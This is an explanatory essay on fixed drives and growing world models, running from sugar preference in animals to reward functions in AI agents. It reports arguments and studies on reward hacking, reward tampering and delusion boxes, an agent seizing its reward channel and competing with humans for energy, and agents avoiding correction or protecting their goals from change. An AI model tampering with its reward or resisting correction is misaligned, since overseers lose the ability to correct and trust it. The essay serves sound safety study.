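# Fixed drives and growing world models in animals, humans and artificial agents

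## Fixed drives, learned world models and the two ways they can go wrong

A fixed drive is an evaluation of states or sensations that an agent's learning does not change. An animal does not have to learn that pain is bad or that sweetness is good, but it does have to learn most of what it knows about the world. Many artificial agents are built the same way. A programmer writes a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent learns how the world behaves and what to do in it. As an agent's learned world model grows and predicts more, do its fixed drives become more dangerous or easier to exploit, or does the extra knowledge keep them in check?

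The taste for sugar is a familiar example. Most newborn mammals, including humans, prefer sweet tastes, according to the twin study *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025). Chimpanzees, horses, rats and human infants share many of the same facial reactions to them, according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015). The usual explanation, given in *The Human Sweet Tooth* (2006), is that sugar provides calories and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. Where food was scarce and did not keep, it made sense to eat ripe fruit on sight. Now that refined sugar is widely available, the same appetite leads to overeating, according to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026).

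Sugar rationing in Britain provided something close to an experiment on this. It began during the Second World War and ended in September 1953, after which sugar consumption nearly doubled (Gracner, Boone and Gertler, 2024). *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average adult ate 41 g a day in early 1953 and about 80 g by the third quarter of 1954, while the rest of the diet barely changed. The study also followed 63,433 people born around that time. Those who were in the womb and then spent their first year or two under rationing later developed cardiovascular disease at a rate about 20% lower than people who had never lived under it. This comparison is based on birth dates and concerns what mothers and infants ate, so it does not measure how adults' own food choices affected their health. The evidence does show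 that people wanted much more sugar than rationing allowed, and that health suffered when more became available.

Whether the sweet drive "went wrong" in 1953 depends on the standard used to judge it. A drive's *intended standard* is whatever the drive is there to serve, which could be reproductive fitness for an evolved drive and is the designer's goal for a programmed one. The damage to this cohort's health was serious, but it probably had little effect on how many children they had, since they were over fifty when Zheng and colleagues began counting their heart attacks. British shoppers also had more options in 1953 without becoming any better at predicting the world. Gaining options is a different change from developing a better world model, though the two often happen together.

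### The parts, and one decision

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to what has just happened. A fixed drive is a reward function, or one term of a larger one, that the agent's learning does not change.

A fixed drive can still vary in strength. The liking for sweetness peaks in childhood and adolescence and then declines, according to *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* (2023), which also describes a learned preference on top of the innate one. In *Dietary sugar exposure in early life* (2026), a study of the same British generation, people who had lived under rationing longest in early life reported liking sweet food less as adults. Early diet may set the strength of the drive itself or shape habits built on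 top of it, and a questionnaire cannot distinguish between the two.

The *world model* is the learned part of the agent that predicts what will happen, including the results of its own actions. *Modelling capacity* is how accurately and how far ahead the model can predict. The *learned value function* is the agent's estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. An agent needs one because reward often comes long after the choice that led to it.

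Suppose a woman passes a bakery with an unfamiliar pastry in the window. Her world model predicts what happens if she goes in: she pays, she bites, there is cream inside. Her value function scores that imagined future at 3, going by pastries she has eaten before, and scores walking on at 2. She goes in. She bites, and the drive returns 9. The value function was too low by 6, so it moves part of the way towards the truth. In the simplest version of the rule,

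new V = old V + α × (r − old V),

where V is the value estimate, r is the reward and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With α at one half, the estimate goes from 3 to 6, and after a second pastry to 7.5. The drive still returns 9.

Her world model has also changed, through a separate correction. She expected cream and found almond paste, which she would have learned whether or not she liked it. Facts correct the world model, while the drive corrects the value function. Nothing in this loop checks whether the pastry was good for her, unless another drive does.

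The drive also responds to a sensor, which can be wrong about the substance. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* (2021) describes mice that sought out bitter food after researchers gave their sweet-sensing cells a receptor for bitter compounds. The same review adds that some taste cells respond to several tastes, so the wiring is less simple than this experiment suggests. The brain also seems to get signals about calories from inside the body, which would explain why *The Insula and Taste Learning* (2017) reports that mice that cannot taste sweetness still come to prefer sugar water to plain water. A real animal has many drives, and a stimulus that fools one may leave the others working.

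### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes maps this division of labour onto brain anatomy. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume belongs to a *learning subsystem*, chiefly the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. These regions "learn from scratch", meaning that their outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. Their learning rules and large-scale wiring are innate, so the claim is weaker than a blank slate. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*, which runs inborn reflexes and supplies the rewards. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* traces every human desire, including those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly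 to the steering subsystem.

Taste signals, for example, reach both subsystems. *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* traces the signal from the tongue to the medulla, in the brainstem, and then through the thalamus to the taste area of the cortex. In rodents, a second branch runs to the amygdala and the lateral hypothalamus. On Byrnes's account, the brainstem and hypothalamus turn the signal into reward, while the cortex learns how different foods taste. The steering subsystem has no concept of a pastry, so it depends on learned predictors to connect its reactions to one.

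The most striking evidence for this comes from cell counts. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) use atlases that sort neurons across the whole mouse brain by the genes they express. The cortex and cerebellum contain huge numbers of neurons but repeat a modest set of types, while deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko reason that a general-purpose learner can grow by copying one module many times, whereas a collection of drives and reflexes needs a special circuit for each job.

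That is a good fit, but it leaves open how much of the variety is related to reward. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's examples, needs elaborate special circuitry but does not involve evaluating anything as good or bad. The stimulation experiments they cite are more directly relevant to drives, because activating particular cell groups in the steering regions of rodents produces thirst, itch or nausea. Chen and Macosko also thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept, so they did not arrive at it independently.

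Byrnes adds evidence from newborns, citing researchers who hold that the cortex does not yet control movements of the eyes, face and limbs at birth. Another argument is that the fine connections between neurons in several learning regions look locally random, and a region could hardly use random connections without first learning what they carry. But Byrnes says the confidence comes mainly from experience, because assuming that the cortex learns from scratch has kept yielding satisfying explanations of other facts. That is a fair reason for Byrnes to keep working from the assumption, though a weaker reason for other people to do so.

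An essay in the magazine Asterisk is sympathetic to Byrnes and notes that his theory overlaps with Yann LeCun's proposed design for intelligent machines, but calls the theory "far from validated in its details". In one of the essay's examples, dopamine neurons in a young songbird respond when a note it sings comes closer to its tutor's song. The urge to copy may well be innate, but the bird had to memorise the song, so the reward depends partly on something learned. The steering regions can change a little too. Byrnes mentions rats that develop a permanently stronger appetite for salt after repeated dangerous salt shortages. He treats this as a change to a single setting in a fixed circuit, which seems right, and the definition of a fixed drive has to allow for such settings.

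Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker reject the central claim because they think the cortex has inborn modules for particular tasks. They could cite some recent experiments. In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied a cortical part of the mouse amygdala that handles inborn reactions to smells. Stimulating the front of this area with light made mice avoid a place, while stimulating the back attracted them. The two ends contain different mixtures of cell types and send their output to different targets. According to Byrnes's map, this tissue should be useless until it has learned something, yet it helps produce reactions that need no learning.

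The taste cortex raises a similar difficulty. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* (2021) describes separate paths from the cortex's sweet and bitter areas to the amygdala. Activating the sweet path makes mice lick plain water as though it were sugary. Byrnes can easily reply that an adult mouse has had its whole life to learn those connections. The smell result is harder to explain this way, but it may be one of the minor exceptions Byrnes expects.

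The broad division has decent support, but its exact border is disputed. The dispute matters a great deal for neuroscience, but less for the question about growing world models. That question requires only that some evaluations stay fixed while an animal learns a large body of knowledge, which is true of mammals wherever the border lies.

### Danger, exploitability and three routes to a bad trigger

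*Danger* is the harm, judged by the intended standard, that an agent does in pursuit of its drive. For example, a robot rewarded for each piece of litter it drops into a bin might tip the bin over and start again. *Exploitability* is how easily a stimulus or another party can trigger the drive to the agent's detriment, judged by the same standard. A prankster could exploit the robot by scattering paper in front of it all afternoon, which would keep it away from the rest of the park.

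Greater modelling capacity could make one of these failures more likely and the other less likely, so there may be no single answer to whether fixed drives "get worse". A robot that predicts badly may never discover the trick with the bin, but the prankster can keep it busy forever. A robot that predicts well might learn to avoid the prankster but find the trick on its own.

It also matters how the agent comes to meet the harmful trigger. Sometimes it is an accident. Antifreeze is sweet and poisonous, and *The Human Sweet Tooth* names it as the cause of a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. Nobody designed it to attract them. Biologists speak of *evolutionary mismatch* when a trait shaped in one environment does harm or loses its use in a new one. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day while the plants they eat respond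 to temperature. As the climate warms, the herds arrive out of step with their food. (Strictly, day length here triggers a behaviour and does not score an outcome, so the caribou illustrate mismatch better than they illustrate a drive.)

Another party may instead design the trigger. Food companies have an obvious interest in products that people find hard to stop eating, and *Food Reward and Food Choice* (2020) says that marketing and labelling have exploited our "hedonic drives", though it offers this as background and does not test it. This route depends on the designer's knowledge of the drive, which can grow while the agent's knowledge stays the same.

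The agent's own search may also turn up a way to score well on the reward while failing the intended standard, which is called *reward hacking*. Chen and Macosko describe an AI agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups and scored higher than it would have by racing. An agent can find such a loop by trial and error. With a good enough world model, it could find one by planning, before ever entering it.

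Refined sugar is an example of all of these routes. People worked out how to concentrate sweetness, firms learned how to sell it, and a toddler can find an open bag of sweets without having learned to do either.

### A worked example

Let x be the sweetness of what an agent eats. Its drive returns exactly x, so sweeter is always better. The true benefit, by the intended standard, is

u(x) = x − x²/20.

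The first term represents nourishment and the second represents harm, which grows faster than nourishment. The slope of u is 1 − x/10, so the benefit rises until x = 10, where it reaches 5, and then falls.

The sweetest natural fruit has x = 8 and gives u = 4.8. The drive is a reliable guide among natural fruits because sweeter ones are always better. Then the agent learns to boil down juice, which takes a model that can predict several steps ahead. The table shows the results. Its third column is for a different drive, which stops rising at 10 and subtracts 0.01 for effort per unit of sweetness.

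| Sweetness x | Score from the simple drive | Score from the capped drive, less effort | True benefit u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (best fruit) | 8 | 7.92 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.90 | 5 |
| 16 | 16 | 9.84 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 9.80 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 9.70 | −15 |

The agent's new skill does it no harm up to x = 12, where u is back at 4.8, and at first it helps slightly. At 16 the agent has lost a third of the benefit it got from fruit, though its drive returns twice the score that fruit did. At 20 the benefit is gone, and at 30 the agent would have done far better to eat nothing. A small effort penalty would not stop the agent from pursuing more sweetness, because each extra unit adds 1 to the score and the penalty subtracts only 0.01.

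A seller offers to exchange the agent's fruit, at x = 8, for a sweet at x = 30. If the agent values one coin as much as one unit of sweetness, it will pay up to 22 coins for the exchange. If it pays 21 and a coin is truly worth one unit of benefit, its net benefit is −36, whereas keeping the fruit would have given it 4.8. Predicting the sweet's taste better would not have prevented this, because the agent already correctly predicted a sweetness of 30. The agent might also foresee the illness, but its drive gives illness no score, so the forecast changes its choice only if being ill would reduce the sweetness it gets later.

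With the capped drive, an agent that can choose any level of sweetness picks x = 10 and gets u = 5, the best result available (or 4.9 if the effort counts as a real loss). This requires both the cap and the effort penalty. Together they make going beyond 10 extra work for no benefit, so getting better at concentrating sugar does no harm. If there were no effort penalty, the agent would be indifferent between 10 and 30 and could end up at either.

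The seller can still exploit the agent by offering the whole sweet or nothing. The capped drive scores the sweet at 9.70 and the fruit at 7.92, so the agent accepts at any price below 1.78 coins and suffers the full −15. The cap removes most of the seller's profit but none of the harm. Only a drive whose score fell at high sweetness would refuse the offer. A cap also doesn't help against antifreeze, because the harm comes from the poison and the sweetness may be moderate. And somebody, or natural selection, has to put the cap in the right place, since a cap at 16 would hold the agent to 3.2.

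Satiety gives animals something like this cap. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) presents a theory in which the reward from food depends on how much the body needs it, so eating becomes less appealing as the need shrinks. The paper also discusses binge eating, in which satiety fails to limit intake. Foods high in fat, sugar or salt may stimulate the brain's reward circuits through opioid signals that satiety doesn't block, so people keep eating when they are no longer hungry.

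## The case that fixed drives get worse as the world model grows

Satiety protects an animal only if it sets in at the right point for the foods the animal eats. A growing world model changes what an agent can find or make, but its drives stay the same. The argument that fixed drives become more dangerous as agents learn starts from this mismatch.

Byrnes is one of them. Others are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and several computer scientists who study *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Byrnes worries that an AI's learned desires will fit its reward function too well, including the function's mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares stress how hard it is to tell in advance what a trained mind will want. The computer scientists ask when an agent would gain more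 by seizing the reward signal than by doing its task. Despite these differences, their arguments share most of five premises.

### Five premises

| Premise | Evidence that tests it |
| --- | --- |
| The drive matches the intended standard only over the range of conditions that shaped it | Experiments with exaggerated stimuli; evolutionary mismatch |
| A better world model brings more states within reach | Comparisons of better and worse learners in the same environment |
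| Searching for a high score favours states where drive and standard disagree | Artificial agents of different capacity under one fixed reward |
| The agent's own sensors and reward process become things it can model and change | Self-stimulation in animals; artificial agents with a chance to tamper |
| Nothing in the drive improves meanwhile | The neuroscience of motivation, including satiety and learned desires |

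The Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli* quotes Yudkowsky's example of a candy bar. The bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food our ancestors ate, so it falls far outside the range where sweetness was a decent sign of healthy food. Biologists call something like this a *supernormal stimulus*, because it draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response evolved for.

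A better world model lets an agent bring about more outcomes, even if its desires stay the same. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which changes your beliefs but not what you want. Such a fact can still change what you do, because decisions also depend on what you expect to happen. When the sweet-eating agent learned to boil down juice, it went from a sweetness of 8 to 30 while its drive stayed the same.

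A planner compares many possible futures and picks the one with the highest score. A future can score highly because it is good or because the drive overrates it, so this choice favors overrated futures. An agent that wandered into new states at random might rarely come to harm. Byrnes thinks learning pushes steadily toward overrated futures, and compares this to a river flowing into the sea. He also invites readers to write down a reward function for supporting human well-being, and promises to explain how an AI could game it. This is a good challenge, but failures to meet it so far don't prove that it can't be met.

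One of his examples shows why it matters whether an agent's world model includes its own reward process. If human feedback is part of the reward, an AI could get better feedback by kidnapping the families of the people who give it. The AI could plan this only if it knew that its reward comes from people and that those people have families.

The premise that the drive does not improve is true by definition if only the agent's learned model changes. But natural selection or a designer can also change the drive. According to the magazine Sapiens, many carnivores, which gain little from tasting sugar, have only broken remnants of a gene for the sweet receptor. Programmers can rewrite a reward function much faster than evolution can disable a gene. The argument therefore requires the model to outgrow the drive before selection or a designer corrects it. Byrnes also discusses freezing an AI's desires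 partway through its learning, which he thinks would cause different problems.

### Ice cream and sucralose

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares in September 2025, makes the overall claim that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book's argument about drives, which is that knowing natural selection produced a mind tells you little about what that mind will want in new conditions. For example, nobody could easily have foreseen our taste for ice cream or sucralose, or for sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same applies to an AI and its training.

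Sucralose shows how strange the things that satisfy a drive can be. It is a modified sugar that triggers the sweet receptors but gives the body almost no energy, so it separates sweetness from the energy that sweetness used to indicate. This separation isn't necessarily harmful. Someone who replaces the sugar in their coffee with sucralose gets less energy, which would have been a real loss to a hungry forager but may be a small benefit to an overfed office worker. (Whether sweeteners have harmful effects of their own is a separate matter.) Ice cream is a better example of a drive leading people to harm themselves.

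The discovery of sucralose complicates the story too. According to an anecdote in *There is way too much serendipity*, a researcher named Phadnis was told to "test" a chlorinated sugar compound, misheard the word as "taste", and found it extremely sweet. Chemists found nearly all the popular synthetic sweeteners by accident. Their knowledge of chemistry let them make the molecule, but nobody planned for it to be sweet. Companies worked out how to manufacture and sell it afterwards. A growing world model can therefore lead to more lucky accidents without helping anyone foresee them.

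Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have a point about the sweetener argument. It establishes that a drive can diverge from its intended standard and that the details are hard to foresee, but not how often this happens or how bad the results are. The fairness of comparing evolution with AI training is also disputed.

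### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the claim that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A drive is a measure of the intended standard, and an agent that pursues the drive makes it a target. This can go wrong in at least two ways, which a better world model affects differently.

One is that selection picks up chance errors. Suppose each option has a true benefit u, and the drive returns

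r = u + e,

where e is a random error unrelated to u. Let both follow normal distributions with mean 0, with variances σᵤ² and σₑ². The expected benefit of an option with score r is then

E[u | r] = r × σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²).

If the two variances are equal, the expected benefit is half the score. For example, if both variances are 1, an agent that picks the best-scoring of 10 options gets an average score of about 2.2 and an average benefit of 1.1. With 1,000 options, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and benefit has doubled, but the agent is still better off for having searched more widely.

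This is milder than many people's idea of Goodhart's law. The effect is worse if the errors are occasionally enormous, because the top score may then come almost entirely from error. The average benefit of the top-scoring option could fall back towards that of an option picked at random, but no lower, as long as the errors are unrelated to the benefits and the options are independent draws from the same pool.

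The other failure is a breakdown at extremes, where the relation between score and benefit changes. The sweetness example has no random error. Past a certain point, the benefit falls without limit as the score rises, reaching −40 at a sweetness of 40. Tasting the food again would average out a chance error that varied between tastings, but it does not help here because the food scores 40 every time.

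Some chance errors come from the agent's forecasts, and a better world model makes these smaller. It doesn't correct errors in the drive itself, and it can take the agent further beyond the familiar range. The pessimistic case therefore depends mostly on drives breaking down at extremes. Whether a drive breaks down there depends on its shape, as the capped drive for sweetness showed.

### When the reward process is part of the world

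Many theorists of advanced agents begin with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which no real computer could run in full. AIXI sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses it as a model of an agent that is separate from its environment, but a real agent's sensors and reward circuits are part of the world it acts on. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

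In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made this precise by adding a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, since it pays 1 whenever it exists. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

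p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work switches once it is two-thirds sure of the box, while one that expects 0.9 has to be about 91% sure. This certainty, p, depends on the agent's world model, and an agent that understands its surroundings poorly may never become sure enough to switch. Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has explored enough for p to be as high as the argument needs, so they describe what the agent eventually learns to do, but not how quickly it learns.

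They also tried other drives. An agent driven to reach a goal, defined by what it observes, will use the box to fake those observations. An agent driven to predict its inputs will use it to feed itself a predictable sequence. But an agent driven to gain knowledge will avoid relying on the box, because it can learn very little from it. This last result complicates a general claim about fixed drives, since the knowledge-seeker's drive is also fixed and its learning is just as powerful. The problem arises when a drive scores a signal that the agent can write itself.

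Ring and Orseau found that an agent in a delusion box could be harmful if the environment could alter its code. Under simplified conditions, the best strategy for a reward-seeking agent is then the same as for an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can collect its perfect reward only while it stays intact. Unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and receive information about the outside world.

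*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a more alarming conclusion with a different argument. Two of the three explain it in The Conversation, in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, using a magic box that displays a number showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience so far fits two theories, that reward follows the number on the box or that it follows the number the camera sees. To test them, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the paper, which refutes the first theory, so it then tries to control what the camera sees. Because more energy can always make the camera slightly safer, the agent ends up competing with humans for all available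 energy.

The conclusion needs six assumptions, which Cohen defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about how its world works.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the theory that reward comes from the signal.
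- Testing the two theories is cheap.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough available actions.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

Cohen admits that the third assumption could easily fail for a program that has only ever seen chessboards, because a chess game is a much simpler description of its world than a planet containing a computer that simulates chess. But he expects economically useful agents to model the real world, where the signal theory is no longer far-fetched. This is probably the most direct argument that a broader world model makes tampering more likely, not just easier.

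Some researchers object that training with rewards does not produce an agent that wants reward, and that an agent trained on chess might just want to win at chess. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue it, so a good general learner has to be capable of seeking reward on purpose. That seems right, but it is less clear that the agent would apply the same strategy to everything else, including the computer that runs the games. Cohen expects it to find the strategy useful there too.

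The objectors also point out that people do not devote their lives to maximising dopamine. Cohen replies that humans are not pure reward learners, because evolution built many goals directly into the brain, such as attraction to other people. Byrnes, by contrast, traces every human desire back to innate rewards. If Cohen is right, ordinary human restraint is weak evidence about how an artificial agent with a single reward channel would behave, and human failures may be weak evidence too.

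### Designs that remove the reason to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) say in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that better planning and prediction should make tampering more common. But they argue that the right design can remove the incentive to tamper, however capable the agent becomes. They draw a diagram of what causes what, and look for a path from the agent's actions, through the reward process, to the reward. If there is no such path, the agent has nothing to gain by influencing that process, whereas a path shows only that it may have something to gain.

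The running example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles switches the reward settings. An ordinary reward-maximiser does best by switching the settings so that both objects earn reward, then collecting both.

One remedy is for the agent to judge every imagined future by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one later. But Everitt and colleagues show that this can lead the agent to avoid correction. In their example, the agent is rewarded for collecting rocks until the user corrects the reward function to favour diamonds. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. One that plans as though no correction were coming neither seeks nor resists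 it, and ends up collecting diamonds. This result assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions.

The agent can also tamper with the information that goes into the reward function. In another version of the grid, it can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the diamonds instead of on the camera image, because an agent that put the pictures there knows they are fake. They credit the idea to Bill Hibbard.

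A better world model would make this kind of drive safer, contrary to what the pessimists expect. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but says that agents without one have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Cohen considers the requirement unworkable because designers would have to supply a perfect model of the real world by hand.

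Everitt and colleagues identify another difficulty, which can arise without any scheming by the agent. Suppose its model stores 90% confidence that an object is a diamond and 10% that it is a rock as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After more training, a new model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that reads those numbers would now reward the opposite behaviour, even though nothing outside the agent has changed. A drive that depends on a learned model therefore has to change when the model's way of representing things changes.

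Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that none of these designs makes the reward function good. An agent that never tampered with its taste sensors or reward settings could still boil down juice until it made itself ill.

### Olds and Milner's rats

The standard biological example of reward tampering is an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current themselves. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button and even forgot to eat and sleep. The 1954 paper's title refers only to "positive reinforcement", meaning that the rats repeated the action that brought the current.

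The experiment does show that reward is a physical process that something other than food or water can trigger, and that an animal will work to trigger it. A rat that stops eating does very badly by the standard of reproductive fitness. This is good evidence that reward processes can be interfered with.

But Olds and Milner found the site, implanted the electrode and supplied the switch, so the rats only had to learn that pressing it was worth repeating. They could learn that by trial and error, and the experiment did not compare animals with better and worse world models, so we cannot tell from it whether a better model would make an animal more likely to find such a shortcut. The rats' persistence also does not prove that they enjoyed the current, since an animal can have an urge to repeat something without taking pleasure in it.

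Everitt and colleagues also cite similar behaviour in humans with implanted electrodes, including a 1986 case report of compulsive self-stimulation. These patients could presumably understand what the device was doing, so understanding does not always protect people once they have the switch. But doctors had installed the electrodes, just as experimenters had for the rats. The larger fear about AI is that an agent will find its own reward channel, take control of it and defend it against everyone else. The rats only pressed a button they had been given, and they did not defend it.

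### Manipulation by someone else

An agent that never tampers with its own reward may still be easy for others to exploit, and a richer world model has mixed effects on this risk. A seller can tempt a very simple sweet-seeking agent only with something sweet that it can taste. An agent that understands pictures, promises and prices will also respond to an advertisement, a subscription or a false claim about what a box contains. Each new belief that the agent connects to its drive gives others another way to manipulate it.

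The same understanding can help the agent recognise a trick. Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. He has learned what smoking does to people's desires without letting smoking change his own. This requires foresight about oneself, which a simpler agent would lack, and a present desire that addiction would frustrate. The sweet-eating agent had no such desire, so foreseeing its illness would not have made it refuse the sweet.

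Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out a common argument that sophisticated agents are unlikely to be exploitable. In that argument, though, exploitation means accepting a series of trades that guarantees the loss of something the agent values. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the drink it started with and less money. A capable agent could well learn to avoid this.

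An agent could avoid every such loss and still be exploitable when judged by the intended standard. The agent that paid 21 coins for a sweet came out one point ahead as measured by its own drive, but far behind in true benefit. Becoming more consistent would only make it accept such trades more reliably.

Recognising manipulation helps more if the agent treats reward as evidence of what somebody wants. In one design that Everitt and colleagues discuss, the agent ignores a source it knows to be untrustworthy. It visits a user it knows to be trustworthy, learns that diamonds are the goal and then collects them. But the agent's idea of its goal changes as it learns, so its drive is no longer strictly fixed. Its judgement also depends on assumptions the designer had to supply about what honest feedback looks like.

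The manipulator may also be an artificial agent with a growing world model of its own. Everitt and colleagues mention, but do not test, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to collect more "likes". If so, the algorithm tampers with its reward by exploiting the drives of the users who provide that reward. A better model of those users would help the algorithm do this even if the users learned nothing new.

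## The case that fixed drives stay safe or are brought under control

Many people keep sweets in the house without eating so many that they become ill. The sweet-eating agent in the worked example could not do this because it cared only about sweetness. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI alignment, expect a more capable agent to do better because of what it learns. On their account, drives train the agent to care about other things, and it then uses its knowledge to protect those things from the drives. The computer scientist Yann LeCun would instead put the drives where learning cannot change them, so that they restrain the agent however much it learns.

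### Learned values that resist the drive

In their *shard theory*, Turner and Pope hold that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led up to it, and is not usually what a trained agent wants. Over time, this process builds "shards", which are learned preferences that become active in situations like the ones that formed them.

Suppose the designer of the litter robot presses a button to give it a reward of 1 whenever it puts a piece of litter in the bin. Just before each reward, the robot was attending to a crisp packet and to the movement of its arm, so the reward strengthens those thoughts. It does not strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot had none.

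Later the robot's world model improves, and it works out that it could press the button itself for a reward of 10. In a day it could collect 100 pieces of litter or press the button 1,000 times. Its value function assigns 1 to each piece of litter and 0 to a press, which it has never tried, so it scores a day of collecting litter at 100 and a day of pressing at 0. It can also foresee that pressing would train it to press again and leave the park dirty. It therefore leaves the button alone.

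A robot that ranked plans by the reward it predicted would compare 10,000 with 100 and head for the button. Much of the disagreement about shard theory is over which of these robots a real learner will resemble. Even the first robot is vulnerable to an accidental press. With a learning rate of one half, a single one would raise its estimate for a press from 0 to 5, and it would then value a day of pressing at 5,000. Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until it can predict how pressing would change it. A better world model makes the agent safer in this case, because only an agent that foresees the change in itself has a reason to avoid it.

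Some theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that a learner will eventually adopt the behaviour that earns the most reward. If the most rewarding thing were a drug on another continent, such a learner would end up travelling there to take it. Turner replies that the theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. He also points out that evolution selected for reproduction without producing people who care above all about having descendants, so selecting for reward need not produce agents that want reward.

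Yudkowsky and Soares use the same fact about evolution as a warning. It supports both sides, because it shows that a trained mind can depart from what trained it, but not whether the departure is good. A robot that comes to care about a clean park suits its designer, but one that comes to enjoy dropping things into bins might empty a bin so that it can fill it again. The second robot would protect its preference as carefully as the first.

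Critics also doubt how many agents the argument covers. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern Branwen has argued against Turner that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Beren Millidge, who writes on neuroscience and machine learning, agrees with Turner about "model-free" methods, which learn useful habits without planning. But Millidge points out that AIXI maximises reward directly, and so does Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program explores many possible sequences of moves and picks the most promising.

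Turner concedes the point about AIXI, and his original argument was about model-free methods. He doubts that tree search guided by a learned evaluation would make an agent pursue reward for its own sake, but suspects that this depends on how much of the agent's thinking at the moment of choice is search. Searching through possible futures is one of the main uses of a better world model, so shard theory is least reassuring about the agents that plan the most. In 2025 Turner also conceded that a language model has already learned about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so it could have thoughts about reward from the start, and training might strengthen them.

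### Never trying the cigarette

People sometimes protect their values as Turner describes. Byrnes refuses to try cigarettes because he does not want to want them, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". The value function learns mostly from experience, so an agent can influence what it will come to want by choosing what to try. If the woman outside the bakery had walked on, her estimate for the pastry would have stayed at 3. Someone who never smokes likewise keeps their estimate for smoking low.

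Byrnes also imagines a man in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament. The man refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is, because he would stop campaigning. An artificial agent might have more direct ways to protect its goals, such as turning down its own learning rate, since editing code is much easier than brain surgery.

These methods protect whatever desires the agent already has. An AI with desires that its designers dislike could avoid the experiences that would correct it, just as the rock-collecting agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid avoided the user. Byrnes accepts this, and judges each case by whether the desires were worth protecting. He doubts that agents will always resist change, since people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades. He allows that these people may be rationalising.

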